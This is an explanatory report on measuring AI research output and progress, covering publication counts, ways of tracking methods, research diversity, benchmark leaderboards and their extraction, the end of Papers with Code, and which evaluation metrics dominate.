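Fields of study and the classifier selected almost the same number of papers, but only 56% of each set overlapped. About five million papers were AI according to at least one method, but only 595,000 were according to all four. The conference papers are a useful check because nearly all of them should count as AI. The classifier did best on them, though this test favours it somewhat because many of those papers were in its training data. It still missed almost a fifth, including a 2014 AAAI paper on selection bias.

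Current totals vary even more, because their compilers also use different databases and cover different fields. Stanford HAI's main series covers computer science, and a separate one covers AI-related papers in the natural sciences. CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) counts English-language AI articles in a collection merged from several databases. By its count, China produced 459,932 articles from 2019 to 2024, 25% of the world total. That implies about 1.8 million articles worldwide, or roughly 300,000 a year. *Quo Vadis?* (2026) reports a much looser measure, the number of articles in *Nature* journals that contain the term "artificial intelligence".

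| Count | Recent value | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI, computer science | About 258,000 in 2024 | 2.5-fold from 2013 to 2024; 6.3% in the last year |
| Stanford HAI, natural sciences | About 80,150 in 2025 | 26% in the last year |
| ETO, English-language articles | About 300,000 a year, 2019–2024 | 119% for China and 35% for the United States from 2019 to 2024 |
| *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, five conferences | 12,026 in 2024 | Tenfold from 2014 to 2024 |
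| *Quo Vadis?*, mentions in *Nature* journals | More than 16,000 in 2025 | More than 70-fold from 2015 to 2025 |

AI research has grown 2.5-fold or tenfold in about a decade, depending on whether the count covers most of computer science or only five leading conferences. The tenfold figure is a little too high because IJCAI, one of the five, was not held in 2014. The natural-science figures suggest that AI is now spreading through other sciences faster than its core is growing, although the two series come from different databases and end in different years.

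### Five subfields at 13 conferences

Defining AI research by venue makes it easier to compare parts of the field. In *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, published in May 2026, Zeyu Li and colleagues compared five subfields using 106,622 full-length papers from 13 conferences between 2000 and 2024.

| Subfield | Conferences | Papers | A distinctive result |
|---|---|---|---|
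| General AI | AAAI, IJCAI | 24,248 | Most stable groups of collaborators in 2020–2024 |
| Computer vision | CVPR, ECCV, ICCV | 28,934 | Most cited; 40.1% of papers in 2020–2024 had authors in more than one country |
| Machine learning | ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS | 23,135 | Share of papers with company authors fell to 11.4% in 2020–2024 |
| Natural language processing | ACL, EMNLP, NAACL | 7,280 | International papers rose from 11.2% to 30.8% |
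| Web and information retrieval | SIGIR, WWW | 23,025 | Strongest company involvement, peaking at 54.9% in 2010–2014 |

The study uses twelve indicators. Five concern citations: the conferences' h-index, how unevenly citations are distributed, how fast they accumulate, how many disciplines they connect, and how often subfields cite one another compared with chance. Five describe collaboration: authors per paper, international collaboration, industry collaboration, and how tightly knit and how stable research groups are. The last two are authors' h-indices and how often authors change topics.

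Citations differ widely between conferences. A conference's h-index is the largest number h such that h of its papers have at least h citations each. CVPR's is 634, while ICML and NeurIPS are between 300 and 400 and several others are near 200. Other subfields also draw more on machine learning than they used to. Vision papers cited it 0.8 times as often as chance would predict in the earliest period and 1.3 times in the latest, and for language papers the ratio rose from 0.6 to 1.1. But authors' h-indices and how often they change topics hardly differ between subfields.

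Research teams grew in every area. The average number of authors on a paper rose from 2.5 in 2000–2004 to 4.5 in 2020–2024 in general AI, and from 3.1 to 5.1 in web and information retrieval.

The finding that papers are cited faster than before needs more caution. Among papers with at least 25 citations, the average time to reach that number fell from 1,150 days to about 700. But a paper from 2022 can be in this group only if it collected its citations quickly, whereas one from 2002 had two decades to do so. Some of the fall in the average would therefore appear even if the pace of citation had not changed.

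The machine learning results are the least reliable. Li and colleagues have 47,383 papers from AAAI, IJCAI, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS over 25 years, but *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* has 56,800 from the same conferences for 2014 to 2024 alone. Li and colleagues excluded short papers and papers without a DOI (a permanent identifier), which many machine learning papers lack. Their data also give no employer for the first authors of some well-known papers, including the one on PyTorch, a widely used software library. A paper with no recorded employers cannot count as having a company author, so missing data may explain part of the fall to 11.4%. Li and colleagues suggest that the fall occurred because companies moved their research in-house.

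### What the counts miss

Work that companies do not publish is probably the most serious gap. Companies build most notable models, but according to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose details such as dataset sizes and training duration for several of their largest systems. Industry's contribution to each year's 100 most-cited AI publications also fell from 19 in 2022 to 6 in 2024. The drop is only indirect evidence of secrecy, because joint papers with universities are counted separately and citation rankings of recent papers can still change. Nobody outside the companies knows how much research they keep private. If the amount is growing, publication counts understate the growth of AI research.

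Preprints create the opposite problem, since the same work may appear on arXiv, at a conference and in a journal. OpenAlex keeps these versions as separate records, which can inflate the number of papers and split their citations. For example, Li and colleagues report that "Attention Is All You Need", the paper that introduced the transformer, had 206,819 citations in Google Scholar, which merges versions, but 6,466 in OpenAlex. Elsewhere in the same study, they give the OpenAlex figure as 21,210. Dunham and colleagues removed duplicates by merging records that matched on at least three items, such as title, abstract and authors' surnames.

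Changes in databases can also distort trends. The OECD warns of a drop in OpenAlex's data in 2024, which it attributes mostly to one-time adjustments and temporary breaks, so Stanford HAI's estimate of 6.3% growth for that year may be too low. Country comparisons are affected more. The share of publications with no known country rose to 39.3% in Stanford HAI's 2024 data, probably because of changes in the metadata, so the reported three-point fall in the US share may not be real.

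The newest difficulty is that AI now helps to write papers. *Quo Vadis?* cites estimates from September 2024 that up to 22% of published work in computer science involved AI-assisted writing. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026) cites a Wiley survey which found that 84% of researchers used AI tools in their work in August 2025, up from 57% a year earlier. *AI and the research assistant* (2026) found that disclosed AI use in economics working papers rose from 3% in the second half of 2024 to 21% in July–October 2026.

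If these tools let researchers write more papers from the same amount of research, publication counts will rise faster than research does. None of these figures measures the size of that effect. AI assistance can also make AI papers harder to identify, because a full-text search may pick up an economics paper that mentions AI only to note that a chatbot corrected the English. Searches limited to titles and abstracts mostly avoid this problem.

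## Following methods through the literature

Analysts can try to follow a single method through a collection of AI papers. They can trace it mainly by its name, so the working definition of a method here is a named technique that authors report using.

Names are an imperfect way to track methods. "LSTM", "LSTM-based" and "Long Short-Term Memory" all refer to one kind of neural network for sequences such as sentences. "CNN" usually means a convolutional neural network, a design common in image recognition, but it can also mean a dataset named after the Cable News Network. Variants are even harder to track because no clear line separates a modified method from a new one. A bidirectional LSTM, which processes a sentence in both directions, could count as an LSTM or as a separate method.

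Authors may also stop mentioning a method that has become very successful. Backpropagation, an algorithm that adjusts the connections in a neural network to reduce its errors, underlies nearly all deep learning. Authors who train a network today rarely have a reason to mention it, so a count of its name could fall while its use grows, even if the count includes synonyms.

### Merging the names of a method

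Consider an invented collection in which some authors write the full name "Long Short-Term Memory", some write "LSTM" and some write both:

| | 2015 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| All papers | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Papers with the full name only | 40 | 10 |
| Papers with the abbreviation only | 20 | 160 |
| Papers with both | 20 | 30 |
| Share by full name | 6% | 2% |
| Share by abbreviation | 4% | 9.5% |
| Share after merging | 8% | 10% |

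The method's share grew modestly, but a search for the full name alone suggests that it fell by two-thirds, and a search for the abbreviation alone suggests that it more than doubled. Adding the two shares gives 10% in 2015 and 11.5% in 2018, which is also wrong because papers with both names count twice. Suppose that another 10 papers in 2015 and 60 in 2018 mention only a bidirectional LSTM. If these count as LSTM papers, the share rises from 9% in 2015 to 13% in 2018.

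Large studies need rules for merging different names for the same method. *AI Marker-based Large-scale AI Literature Mining* (Yao, Ye and colleagues, 2020) deletes digits and plural endings, ignores capitalization, and pairs an abbreviation with a full name if the initials match and there is only one candidate. It makes exceptions for names such as "C4.5", but without a similar exception, GPT-2 and GPT-3 would become the same method. *Intern-Atlas* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a table of known names and prefers the longest match, so that "GPT-4 Turbo" takes precedence over "GPT-4". The table has 9,545 names for 8,155 methods, or about 1.2 per method, so it probably misses many alternative names.

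The number of methods a study finds depends on such choices. Yao and colleagues' program found 171,677 methods in 122,446 papers. Wu and colleagues searched more than a million papers, but they started with a list of 247 well-known methods and added a name only if it appeared in the method sections of at least three papers and one of the researchers approved it.

### Topic models

A topic model needs no list of names. It looks for groups of words that tend to occur in the same documents. The best-known kind, Latent Dirichlet Allocation (LDA), treats every document as a mixture of topics and every topic as a set of words with different probabilities. It works roughly as follows:

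1. The analyst chooses the number of topics, for example 100.
2. The program assigns every word in every document to a topic at random.
3. It then reassigns the words one at a time, favouring topics that are already common in the same document and that already contain the same word elsewhere.
4. After many rounds, words such as "parser", "treebank" and "dependency" end up together, and a person reads the list and gives the topic a name.

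In 2008, Hall, Jurafsky and Manning, in *Studying the History of Ideas Using Topic Models*, applied LDA to about 12,500 papers on computational linguistics. They kept 36 topics from a first run, chose starting words for 10 more that the run had missed, and used all 46 to guide a second run. LDA takes no account of dates, so they calculated each topic's yearly share afterwards:

p(z | y) = (1/C) · Σ p(z | d)

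Here p(z | d) is the share of paper d that belongs to topic z, the sum runs over all papers from year y, and C is the number of those papers. If a year had three papers, and statistical translation made up 60% of the first, 30% of the second and none of the third, the topic's share for that year would be 30%.

Probabilistic models became more common from around 1988, and statistical translation later overtook older rule-based translation. Research on meaning declined steeply from 1978 to 2001. Hall and colleagues also examined the ten papers from 1988 that were most typical of the new probabilistic and classification topics. Six were about speech or came from authors who had already published on speech recognition, a field that had adopted statistics early. This suggests that speech researchers brought statistical methods into the study of written language, although ten papers is a small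 sample.

In one of their curves, applied research seems to surge around 1990 and then fall back. The cause was speech recognition, whose share jumped from 1989 to 1994, the same years that the US defence research agency DARPA held a series of workshops on speech and language. The collection included the workshop papers, so the surge is weak evidence of a change in the field as a whole.

Topic models are better at finding broad themes than at following particular methods. The most typical words in Hall and colleagues' probabilistic topic include "model", "word", "probability" and "data", which could describe dozens of techniques. Another of their topics consisted of French function words such as "de" and "les". Results also vary between models. In *What Can Topic Models of PMLA Teach Us About the History*, Goldstone and Underwood each modelled the same journal of literary scholarship, using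 different software, lists of ignored words and numbers of topics. Their results only partly overlapped.

### Extracting named methods

To follow a particular method, researchers can train a program to mark names in sentences, a task called entity extraction. Yao and colleagues did this for methods, datasets and metrics in AI papers from 2005 to 2019. They first used a program to divide each paper into introduction, methodology, experiment and conclusion, with 92.8% accuracy. They then searched only the methodology and experiment sections, where a name is more likely to refer to something the authors used. *Revealing the Technology Development of Natural Language Processing* (2026) takes its names from full texts rather than abstracts, partly because abstracts may leave out methods, datasets, metrics or tools.

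Ten graduate students labelled 10,410 sentences to train and test the extraction program. With some added rules, the program had a precision of 0.853 and a recall of 0.876. These scores are much better than those of Gupta and Manning's early pattern-matching program, although the test sets differ. Yao and colleagues then traced each method to the paper that introduced it by finding the reference that most often followed the method's name. In a manual check of 800 methods, the traced paper was correct in 92.5% to 98% of cases, depending on how often other papers had cited the method.

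The support vector machine, a classic technique for sorting data into categories, was among the ten most used methods in every year. "LDA" was widely used until 2015, and Yao and colleagues attribute its later decline to the rise of deep learning. They take LDA to be the topic model, but the abbreviation also stands for linear discriminant analysis, a statistical method long popular in face recognition. They mention this ambiguity but do not resolve it. Face recognition datasets also became less popular, falling from 43% of the uses of the ten most popular datasets in 2005 to 9% in 2019. The decline in "LDA" may therefore reflect declines in two unrelated methods.

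Yao and colleagues also conclude that new methods now spread faster. In their example, researchers applied the transformer to far more datasets within two years than a method from 2005. But they date the transformer to 2018, although it became public in 2017, so their two-year window leaves out its earliest and probably slowest months. A method also has more datasets to spread to in a larger field. The general finding is plausible, but this comparison exaggerates the difference in speed.

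### What drives shifts in language research

Counts of methods show what changed but not why. In *A Diachronic Analysis of Paradigm Shifts in NLP Research*, Pramanick, Hou and colleagues (2023) looked for causes by extracting tasks, datasets, metrics and methods from 55,366 language-processing papers published between 1979 and 2022.

They first predicted the number of different tasks in a year from the totals of all four kinds of name up to the year before:

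Y(t) = r₀ + Σ rᵢ · Xᵢ(t − 1)

Y(t) is the number of tasks, each Xᵢ is one of the four totals, and a larger coefficient rᵢ means a stronger association. Over the whole period, the coefficients were 3.50 for tasks, 2.92 for methods, 1.07 for datasets and 0.54 for metrics. Pramanick and colleagues conclude that tasks and methods are the main drivers of research, followed by datasets, and that metrics matter little.

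This is weak evidence, because all these totals grow with the literature and would predict one another fairly well even if none influenced the rest. The results for shorter periods are weaker still. If each year is one data point, as the formula implies, the period from 2018 to 2022 has five points for estimating five numbers, and a formula with five adjustable numbers can fit almost any five points perfectly. The finding that datasets mattered most in that period therefore deserves little weight.

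In the second part of the study, the researchers took 16 tasks and measured how fast each one's share of papers changed and how much the names mentioned alongside it changed. They then used an algorithm that infers the direction of cause and effect from statistical patterns, under assumptions about how the data arose. For 2018–2022, the strongest influence on eight of the tasks was a method, on six it was another task, and on two it was a dataset. The strongest influence on machine translation, for example, was the transformer.

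The rankings look more decisive than the numbers behind them:

| Influence on machine translation, 2018–2022 | Kind | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Transformers | Method | 0.2515 |
| METEOR | Metric | 0.2507 |
| Language generation | Task | 0.2503 |
| WMT | Dataset | 0.2470 |

The gap between first and last place is less than 2%. METEOR, an automatic score for translations, scores almost the same as the transformer, which hardly fits the conclusion that metrics have minimal impact. The measure of change also ignores direction, so a method that vanishes from translation papers can score as highly as one that comes to dominate them. Pramanick and colleagues checked that their causal diagram held up when they added random noise, but they left out funding and authors' employers, either of which could promote a method and a task at the same time. The results are best read as a record of which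 names rose and fell together.

### Linking a method to its successors

Methods often build on earlier ones, and a graph can record these connections. Yao and colleagues link two methods of a similar kind if the paper that introduced one mentions the other in its experiment section. Their graph for generative adversarial networks, in which one network creates images or other data and a second tries to tell its output from real examples, covers 75% of the methods in a published survey. However, researchers mention many methods in experiments only to compare results, so a link is not good evidence that one method builds on the other.

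Wu and colleagues address this by recording the type of each link. They used 1,030,314 papers from 1965 to 2025. A language model reads the text of a citing paper and gives each citation one of seven labels. Four indicate descent: the new method extends, improves, replaces part of, or adapts the old one. The other three cover borrowed components, comparisons and background. Except for background links, the model must also quote passages that state the problem with earlier work and how the new method addresses it. A separate program discards a link if the quotations are not in the paper or the dates are in the wrong order. The resulting graph has 9,410,201 links.

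One line of descent in image recognition runs from VGG, a deep convolutional network, to ResNet, which made much deeper networks trainable, and then to ResNeXt, ConvNeXt and ConvNeXt V2. Starting from ConvNeXt V2, the search program recovered all five in the right order. It also put Caffe, a software library, before VGG, though Caffe is not an ancestor of VGG in any useful sense.

To test the graph more broadly, Wu and colleagues used 30 influential surveys as a record of expert opinion. A language model extracted the methods and connections from each survey, and researchers corrected the results by hand. This gave 2,268 methods (nodes), 1,462 connections (edges) and 133 longer chains.

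| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Survey methods present in the graph | 91.0% |
| Survey connections that the graph contains as a path | 89.7% |
| Those paths that have the right meaning | 92.0% |
| Methods recovered in the 133 chains | 84.8% |
| Steps recovered in the 133 chains | 79.0% |
| Accuracy of the labels on links | 70.4% |

Multiplying the second and third figures gives about 83%, so the graph correctly reproduces roughly 1,200 of the 1,462 connections. This is a good result, but a path can pass through several other methods, which makes it easier to find than a direct link. The surveys also can't show how many of the graph's other links are wrong. The last row implies that about three in ten labels are incorrect. A stronger model labelled 93.0% correctly, but Wu and colleagues used it only for checking. The graph seems reliable enough to suggest where a well-known method came from,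 but not to settle whether one paper extended another or merely improved it.

### Has AI research narrowed?

If a few methods displace the rest, researchers may neglect alternatives that would later prove useful. Backpropagation, for example, was unfashionable for decades before faster computers made it practical. In *A narrowing of AI research?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos looked for such a loss of diversity in AI papers on arXiv up to August 2020. They used a topic model that sets the number of topics automatically, and kept 557 topics after removing generic or uninterpretable ones.

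They measured diversity in three ways. Balance is how evenly papers are spread over topics. Weitzman diversity is how different the topics are from one another, regardless of their size. The Rao-Stirling index combines the two:

D = Σ pᵢ · pⱼ · dᵢⱼ

where pᵢ and pⱼ are the shares of two topics, dᵢⱼ is the distance between them, and the sum runs over all pairs. Topics are close if they often appear in the same papers. With two equally common topics at a distance of 1, D is 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.25. It falls to 0.09 if one topic grows to 90%, and to 0.05 if the topics stay equal but their distance shrinks to 0.2. Weitzman diversity would not register the first of these changes.

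Balance and the Rao-Stirling index rose strongly after 2012 and levelled off from 2017. Weitzman diversity mostly rose and levelled off earlier. The pattern was broadly similar with another topic model, another definition of AI, and equal samples of 1,000 papers a year, though some versions ended in a decline. "Stagnation" therefore describes the result better than "narrowing".

Papers with company authors were less diverse than others on every measure, and other researchers cited them about twice as often. The difference in diversity is less clear for individual organisations. In twelve statistical models using balance or the Rao-Stirling index, companies always came out as less diverse than other organisations of similar output, but by my reading the difference was significant at the 5% level in only three.

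 Some prestigious American universities, including MIT and Stanford, were among the narrowest organisations of all.

The claim faces several objections, some of which Klinger and colleagues raise themselves. Relative measures can hide growth, since a minority approach may lose share even while the number of papers on it rises. Some diversity may be of little value, for example if researchers keep using an old technique because they lack the skills or computers for a better one. 94% of the AI papers in the collection date from after 2012, so part of the earlier rise in diversity may only reflect more kinds of researchers starting to post on arXiv. Zhou and colleagues, who used a different collection, found that topics were already becoming less equal in size after about 2012.

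Text analysis can also create the appearance of concentration. In *Predicting the Future of AI with AI*, Krenn, Buffoni and colleagues (2022) built a network of 64,719 concepts from 143,000 arXiv papers, linking two concepts whenever they appeared in the same title or abstract. Over time, a small group of concepts accounted for a growing share of the links. Krenn and colleagues suggest that a few methods such as deep learning had come to dominate, or that authors had begun to use more consistent terms. Some of the best-connected "concepts", including the top one in 2011, "experimental result", are not research subjects.

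The rapid rise of foundation models after 2022 is clearer evidence of concentration, at least in methods. But researchers can apply one kind of model to very different subjects, and the studies that recorded this rise did not measure diversity across the whole field. AI research probably relies on fewer basic methods now than it did in 2015, but whether it covers fewer subjects is much less certain.

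### Predicting which concepts researchers will combine

Krenn and colleagues built their network mainly to make predictions. They took pairs of concepts that had not appeared together one, three or five years before 2021, and had programs rank 10 million such pairs by how likely they were to appear together by 2021. The best programs relied on features chosen by people, such as how many neighbours each concept had and how many the two shared. Programs that learned their own features from the network did worse.

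The measure of success was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen pair that became linked ranks above a randomly chosen one that did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The best result was about 0.93 for pairs that appeared together at least once, and above 0.995 for pairs that did so in at least three papers. Krenn and colleagues checked for errors such as duplicated data but could not explain why the second task was so easy.

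Even when the AUC is high, most predictions can be wrong, because only about 1–3% of the pairs became linked. Suppose 200,000 of the 10 million pairs did, and a program flags 80% of these and 10% of the others, which is roughly what an AUC of 0.93 allows. It would flag 160,000 pairs correctly and 980,000 wrongly, so only 14% of its predictions would come true. That is seven times better than chance and could help someone looking for ideas, but it is far from reliable for any particular pair.

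Even a correct prediction only means that two terms will appear in the same title or abstract. A program that predicted the pair "transformer" and "image recognition" would have been right about what researchers would try, but it would not have shown that transformers would work well on images, because the abstract might report a failure.

The method also can't predict a concept that nobody has named yet, and some of the most important changes in AI have come from new methods. Krenn and colleagues drew up their list of concepts from papers up to 2020, so even the five-year test, which starts from the 2016 network, could include later terms that a real forecaster in 2016 would not have had.

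A follow-up, *Forecasting high-impact research topics via machine learning on evolving knowledge graphs* (2024), tries to predict which new pairs will have a high impact. With 141 features and training data from 2016, its program reached an AUC of 0.948 on a 2019 test set. This is closer to what a funder or a student choosing a topic would want to know, but influence within the literature is not the same as technical progress.

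## Tasks and the benchmarks that stand for them

Measuring progress on a task such as question answering requires test problems and a scoring rule. *AxCell* (Kardas, Czapla and colleagues, 2020) therefore defines a leaderboard, or ranked list of results, by its task, dataset and metric. A result consists of these three plus a score.

One of their examples is EfficientNet, a family of neural networks for recognising images. One version named the object in 84.4% of ImageNet's test photographs on its first guess, and in 97.1% within five guesses. On Stanford Cars, a dataset of car photographs, EfficientNet scored 94.7%. All three results are for image classification but belong to different leaderboards, so the gap between 84.4% and 94.7% is not evidence of progress. *ORKG-Leaderboards* (2023) reports an average of about four task-dataset-metric triples per paper.

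The name of a task is a poor guide to what a test requires. Some question-answering datasets supply a passage that contains the answer, so a system only has to find the right words. Others supply only the question, so the system must have learned the answer in training or look it up. Others contain questions about photographs. A chart labelled "question answering" could combine results from all of these.

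The name of a dataset isn't enough to identify the task either. Koch, Denton and colleagues write in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (2021) that ImageNet began as a test of recognising and locating objects, but researchers now regularly use it for image generation too. A recognition program receives a photograph and returns a label, while a generation program produces new pictures, which researchers compare with the real ones. Scores on the two tasks aren't comparable, even though both use the same photographs.

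### Arranging tasks in a hierarchy

To compare progress in broad areas such as vision and language, analysts need to know which tasks belong to which area. *A curated, ontology-based, large-scale knowledge graph of artificial intelligence tasks and benchmarks* (Blagec, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2021) presents the Intelligence Task Ontology (ITO) for this purpose. An ontology is a formal description of categories and the relations between them.

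The data came from Papers with Code. A program imported them, and two experts then spent several months sorting the tasks into a hierarchy and merging different names for the same metric. The first version covers publications from 2000 to August 2021:

| Contents of ITO, version 1.0 | Number |
|---|---|
| Papers | 7,649 |
| Benchmark results | 26,495 |
| Benchmark datasets | 3,633 |
| Classes of AI process (tasks and groups of tasks) | 1,100 |
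| Top-level classes, such as vision | 16 |
| Links between items | 685,560 |

Each result links to a model, a dataset, a metric and a class. For example, one result is for the language model DeBERTa-1.5B on the Words in Context dataset, and its class is word sense disambiguation, the task of working out which meaning of a word a sentence uses. Users can search the links with SPARQL, a query language for this kind of data. They could retrieve all accuracy scores since 2015 on any task under vision, including tasks several levels down. Blagec and colleagues used ITO to study which metrics researchers report and to compare progress across the 16 areas.

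A class can have more than one parent. "Image question answering" is under both language and vision, which seems right, but it means that adding up the areas' totals counts some results twice.

The hierarchy is also one of several possible arrangements. *LEGOBench* (2024), a test for programs that build leaderboards, puts datasets at the top and tasks below them. Papers with Code linked tasks to subtasks, and Koch and colleagues found that some of these links were circular. Blagec and colleagues rely on their long manual curation for accuracy and do not report how often the two experts agreed. Small differences between neighbouring classes therefore deserve less trust than differences between vision and language.

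Most leaderboards are short. *LEGOBench* counts 70,559 entries on 11,470 Papers with Code leaderboards, an average of about six each. This is often too few to show a trend, which is one reason to group tasks.

### From tables in papers to leaderboards

Anyone could add a result to Papers with Code if it came from a public preprint, conference paper or journal article. The site also searched arXiv automatically for papers that used known datasets. Koch and colleagues found these matches noisy, because the search could link a paper to a dataset just for mentioning its name several times.

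Volunteers cannot read every paper, and they make mistakes when copying numbers, so several groups have tried to automate the work. They often report accuracy as an F1 score, which combines precision (P) and recall (R):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The F1 score is high only if precision and recall are both high. A program with 90% precision and 10% recall gets a score of 18%.

Hou, Jochim and colleagues (2019), in *Identification of Tasks, Datasets, Evaluation Metrics, and Numeric Scores*, describe what they believe was the first attempt to build leaderboards for language research automatically. Their program collected each paper's title, abstract, sentences about the experiments, and table captions and headings. For each of 77 known triples of task, dataset and metric, it predicted whether the paper reported a result. It then looked for the bold number whose column heading and caption best matched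 the triple, since authors usually print their best scores in bold.

The program was fairly good at finding triples, with an F1 of 67.8%, but this dropped to 11.8% when it also had to find the score. Many errors came from reading tables in PDF files, where the program missed headings or bold type. Bold type was also an imperfect guide, because only 18 of 23 leaderboard scores in a sample of ten papers were in bold, and some authors put other people's results in bold. Hou and colleagues also tried the program on 3,850 older papers and checked its top ten predictions for each of ten leaderboards. Only five of these predictions were entirely correct, including the score.

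Kardas and colleagues used the source code for typesetting papers instead of PDF files, because the source marks table rows and columns explicitly. Their program, AxCell, finds the tables that contain results and labels each cell as a dataset, metric, model or something else. It then uses the surrounding text to match every number to a leaderboard, and keeps only the paper's best result on each leaderboard. On papers from Hou and colleagues' collection, AxCell raised the F1 score for complete results from 7.5% to 25.8%.

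The program was still too unreliable to run unsupervised, so Papers with Code used it to help human reviewers. When a reviewer selected a number, the program suggested five leaderboards for it. In a test with correctly labelled tables and hand-made lists of search words, the five suggestions included the right leaderboard for 85% of results in speech recognition and 97% in semantic segmentation, the task of assigning every pixel of an image to a category.

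Large language models have made it easy to copy results from papers. In *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, Ritzert (2026) used them to extract 27,723 results from 885 papers on learning from networks, such as molecules or linked web pages. When six models read the same ten papers, their numbers differed by more than rounding in only 30 of 16,298 comparisons, excluding one dataset with inconsistent units.

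| Complete results, including the score | Test papers | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues, 2019 | 118 | 10.8% | 13.1% | 11.8% |
| Kardas and colleagues, 2020 | 516 | 37.4% | 23.2% | 28.7% |
| Ritzert, 2026 | 10 | 99.2% | 63.9% | 78% |

The tests differ, and Ritzert's is small, covers one field and leaves out some results already known to be incompatible, but the improvement is too large for these differences to explain all of it. *Efficient Performance Tracking* (2024) points out that earlier test sets were incomplete, so a program could lose points for finding a real result that the annotators had missed. Its own set is small but fully labelled, with 43 papers and 138 triples.

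The remaining difficulty is deciding which results are comparable. Two papers may use the same dataset and metric but divide the data differently between training and testing. Rejecting results that might not be comparable produces a leaderboard with few false entries but many gaps. Ritzert's program at first recognised 96.1% of the datasets in the test papers, but it kept only 62.1% after this step.

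### The end of Papers with Code

Papers with Code started in 2018 and joined Facebook's AI division the next year, with assurances that it would remain a "neutral, open and free resource". According to Coursera, the site closed in July 2025. In a later online discussion, a commenter who says he managed the team after the acquisition wrote that Facebook had let the site "rot". If so, its coverage may have thinned well before it closed.

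Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, has a *paperswithcode Archive* that preserves the data as they stood at the end of that month. The archive lists about 576,000 papers and 15,000 datasets and includes evaluation tables. In *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible*, López-Moreno, Kim and Dolores-Cuenca (2026) nevertheless consider some of the information not fully recoverable, partly because many entries came from third parties rather than the papers' authors.

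There are now at least two successors. Since February 2026, Hugging Face has let datasets on its main site host leaderboards, to which users can submit results (Hugging Face, 2026). López-Moreno and colleagues note that the models evaluated must be publicly available there. This rules out most of the strongest models, because their developers keep them private.

The other is a revival of Papers with Code that the Hugging Face engineer Niels Rogge launched at a new address in May 2026. In *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features* (2026), he reported about 3,000 results after one week. A leaderboard there can have several metrics, such as error rate and speed for speech recognition. AI agents read the papers. In *Reviving Papers with Code* (2026), Rogge wrote that he was checking the results himself and had so far included only influential papers that he knew to be state of the art.

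This choice matters to anyone who wants to continue an old series. If a benchmark had 40 new results in 2024 and the new site lists only the three best from 2026, the joined series shows a 93% fall in use that may never have happened. Record scores are safer to continue, because the new site looks for the papers that set them. Researchers can also fill the gap from the papers themselves, and programs like Ritzert's make this much easier than it was in 2020. Nobody has yet done this for the whole field, so most broad studies of benchmarks, including Ott and colleagues' analysis of 3,765 of them, stop before the break.

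### Which metrics dominate

*A critical analysis of metrics used for measuring progress in artificial intelligence* (Blagec, Dorffner and colleagues, 2020) covers 32,209 results on 2,298 datasets from Papers with Code. Contributors had entered 812 different metric names, 63 of which were variants of "F1 score". After cleaning the names, the researchers had 187 metrics, plus 271 names, such as "All" and "Test", that they could not assign to any metric.

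Accuracy, the share of correct answers, was the most common metric and appeared on 38% of the datasets. Precision followed with 16% and F-measures, mainly the F1 score, with 13%. Contributors recorded only one metric for 77.2% of the datasets. This probably overstates how often researchers rely on a single number, since a contributor may have copied only one of several metrics from a paper.

Accuracy is misleading when one answer is much more common than the others. Suppose 50 of 1,000 scans show a tumour. Program A labels every scan healthy, so it is 95% accurate but finds no tumours. Program B finds 40 of the tumours and wrongly flags 60 healthy scans, so it is 93% accurate.

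| Metric | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95% | 93% |
| F1 score for finding tumours | 0 | 0.53 |
| F1 score for finding healthy scans | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 87% |
| Matthews correlation coefficient | 0 | 0.54 |

The useless program has the higher accuracy. The F1 score corrects this only if tumours count as the positive class, because it ignores correct answers in the negative class. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on tumours and on healthy scans. The Matthews correlation coefficient uses all four combinations of prediction and truth and runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for guessing. These last two measures rank the programs sensibly, but neither was used for any of the 2,298 datasets.

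Metrics for generated text have other faults. BLEU can give a good translation a low score for using unexpected words, yet it was the only metric in 80.2% of the cases where contributors recorded it. Researchers also score question answering with BLEU, which was designed for translation, and ROUGE, which was designed for summaries. ROUGE has several versions, and many entries don't specify which one.

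Blagec and colleagues conclude that the large majority of metrics in use may give an inadequate picture of performance. This remains uncertain because they did not measure how many of the datasets are unbalanced, and accuracy is much less of a problem on a dataset with equal numbers of each category. Their study is good evidence that researchers rarely use safer metrics, but it doesn't establish how many reported advances are spurious.

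### A few datasets and many tasks

A few datasets account for most of the research on a typical task. Koch and colleagues measured this for 133 tasks on Papers with Code with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. If xᵢ is the number of times that papers on a task use dataset i, and n is the number of datasets, then

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n Σⱼ xⱼ)

Koch and colleagues multiply G by n/(n − 1) to correct for small samples. The result is 0 if papers use all datasets equally and 1 if they all use the same one. With four datasets used 70, 10, 10 and 10 times, the differences add up to 360 and the denominator is 800, so G is 0.45, or 0.60 after the correction.

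By 2020, the median for real tasks was also 0.60. After adjusting for task size and age, Koch and colleagues estimate that the coefficient rose by 0.113 from 2015 to 2020. The estimated rise was smaller in language research, where the size and even the direction of the change depended on the statistical model.

Many of the popular datasets came from other tasks. In the median task, borrowed datasets accounted for 57.8% of use, and the figure varied widely by field:

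| Field | Use of borrowed datasets (median task) | Datasets created for the task itself (median task) |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 57.8% | 62.5% |
| Computer vision | 71.9% | 53.3% |
| Language | 27.4% | 76.0% |
| General methods | 74.1% | 52.6% |

A task that matched both overall medians might have eight datasets, five made for it and three borrowed from other tasks, yet researchers would use the borrowed ones more. Image generation is the extreme case, with only 7.49% of papers using a dataset made for that purpose. Datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all use.

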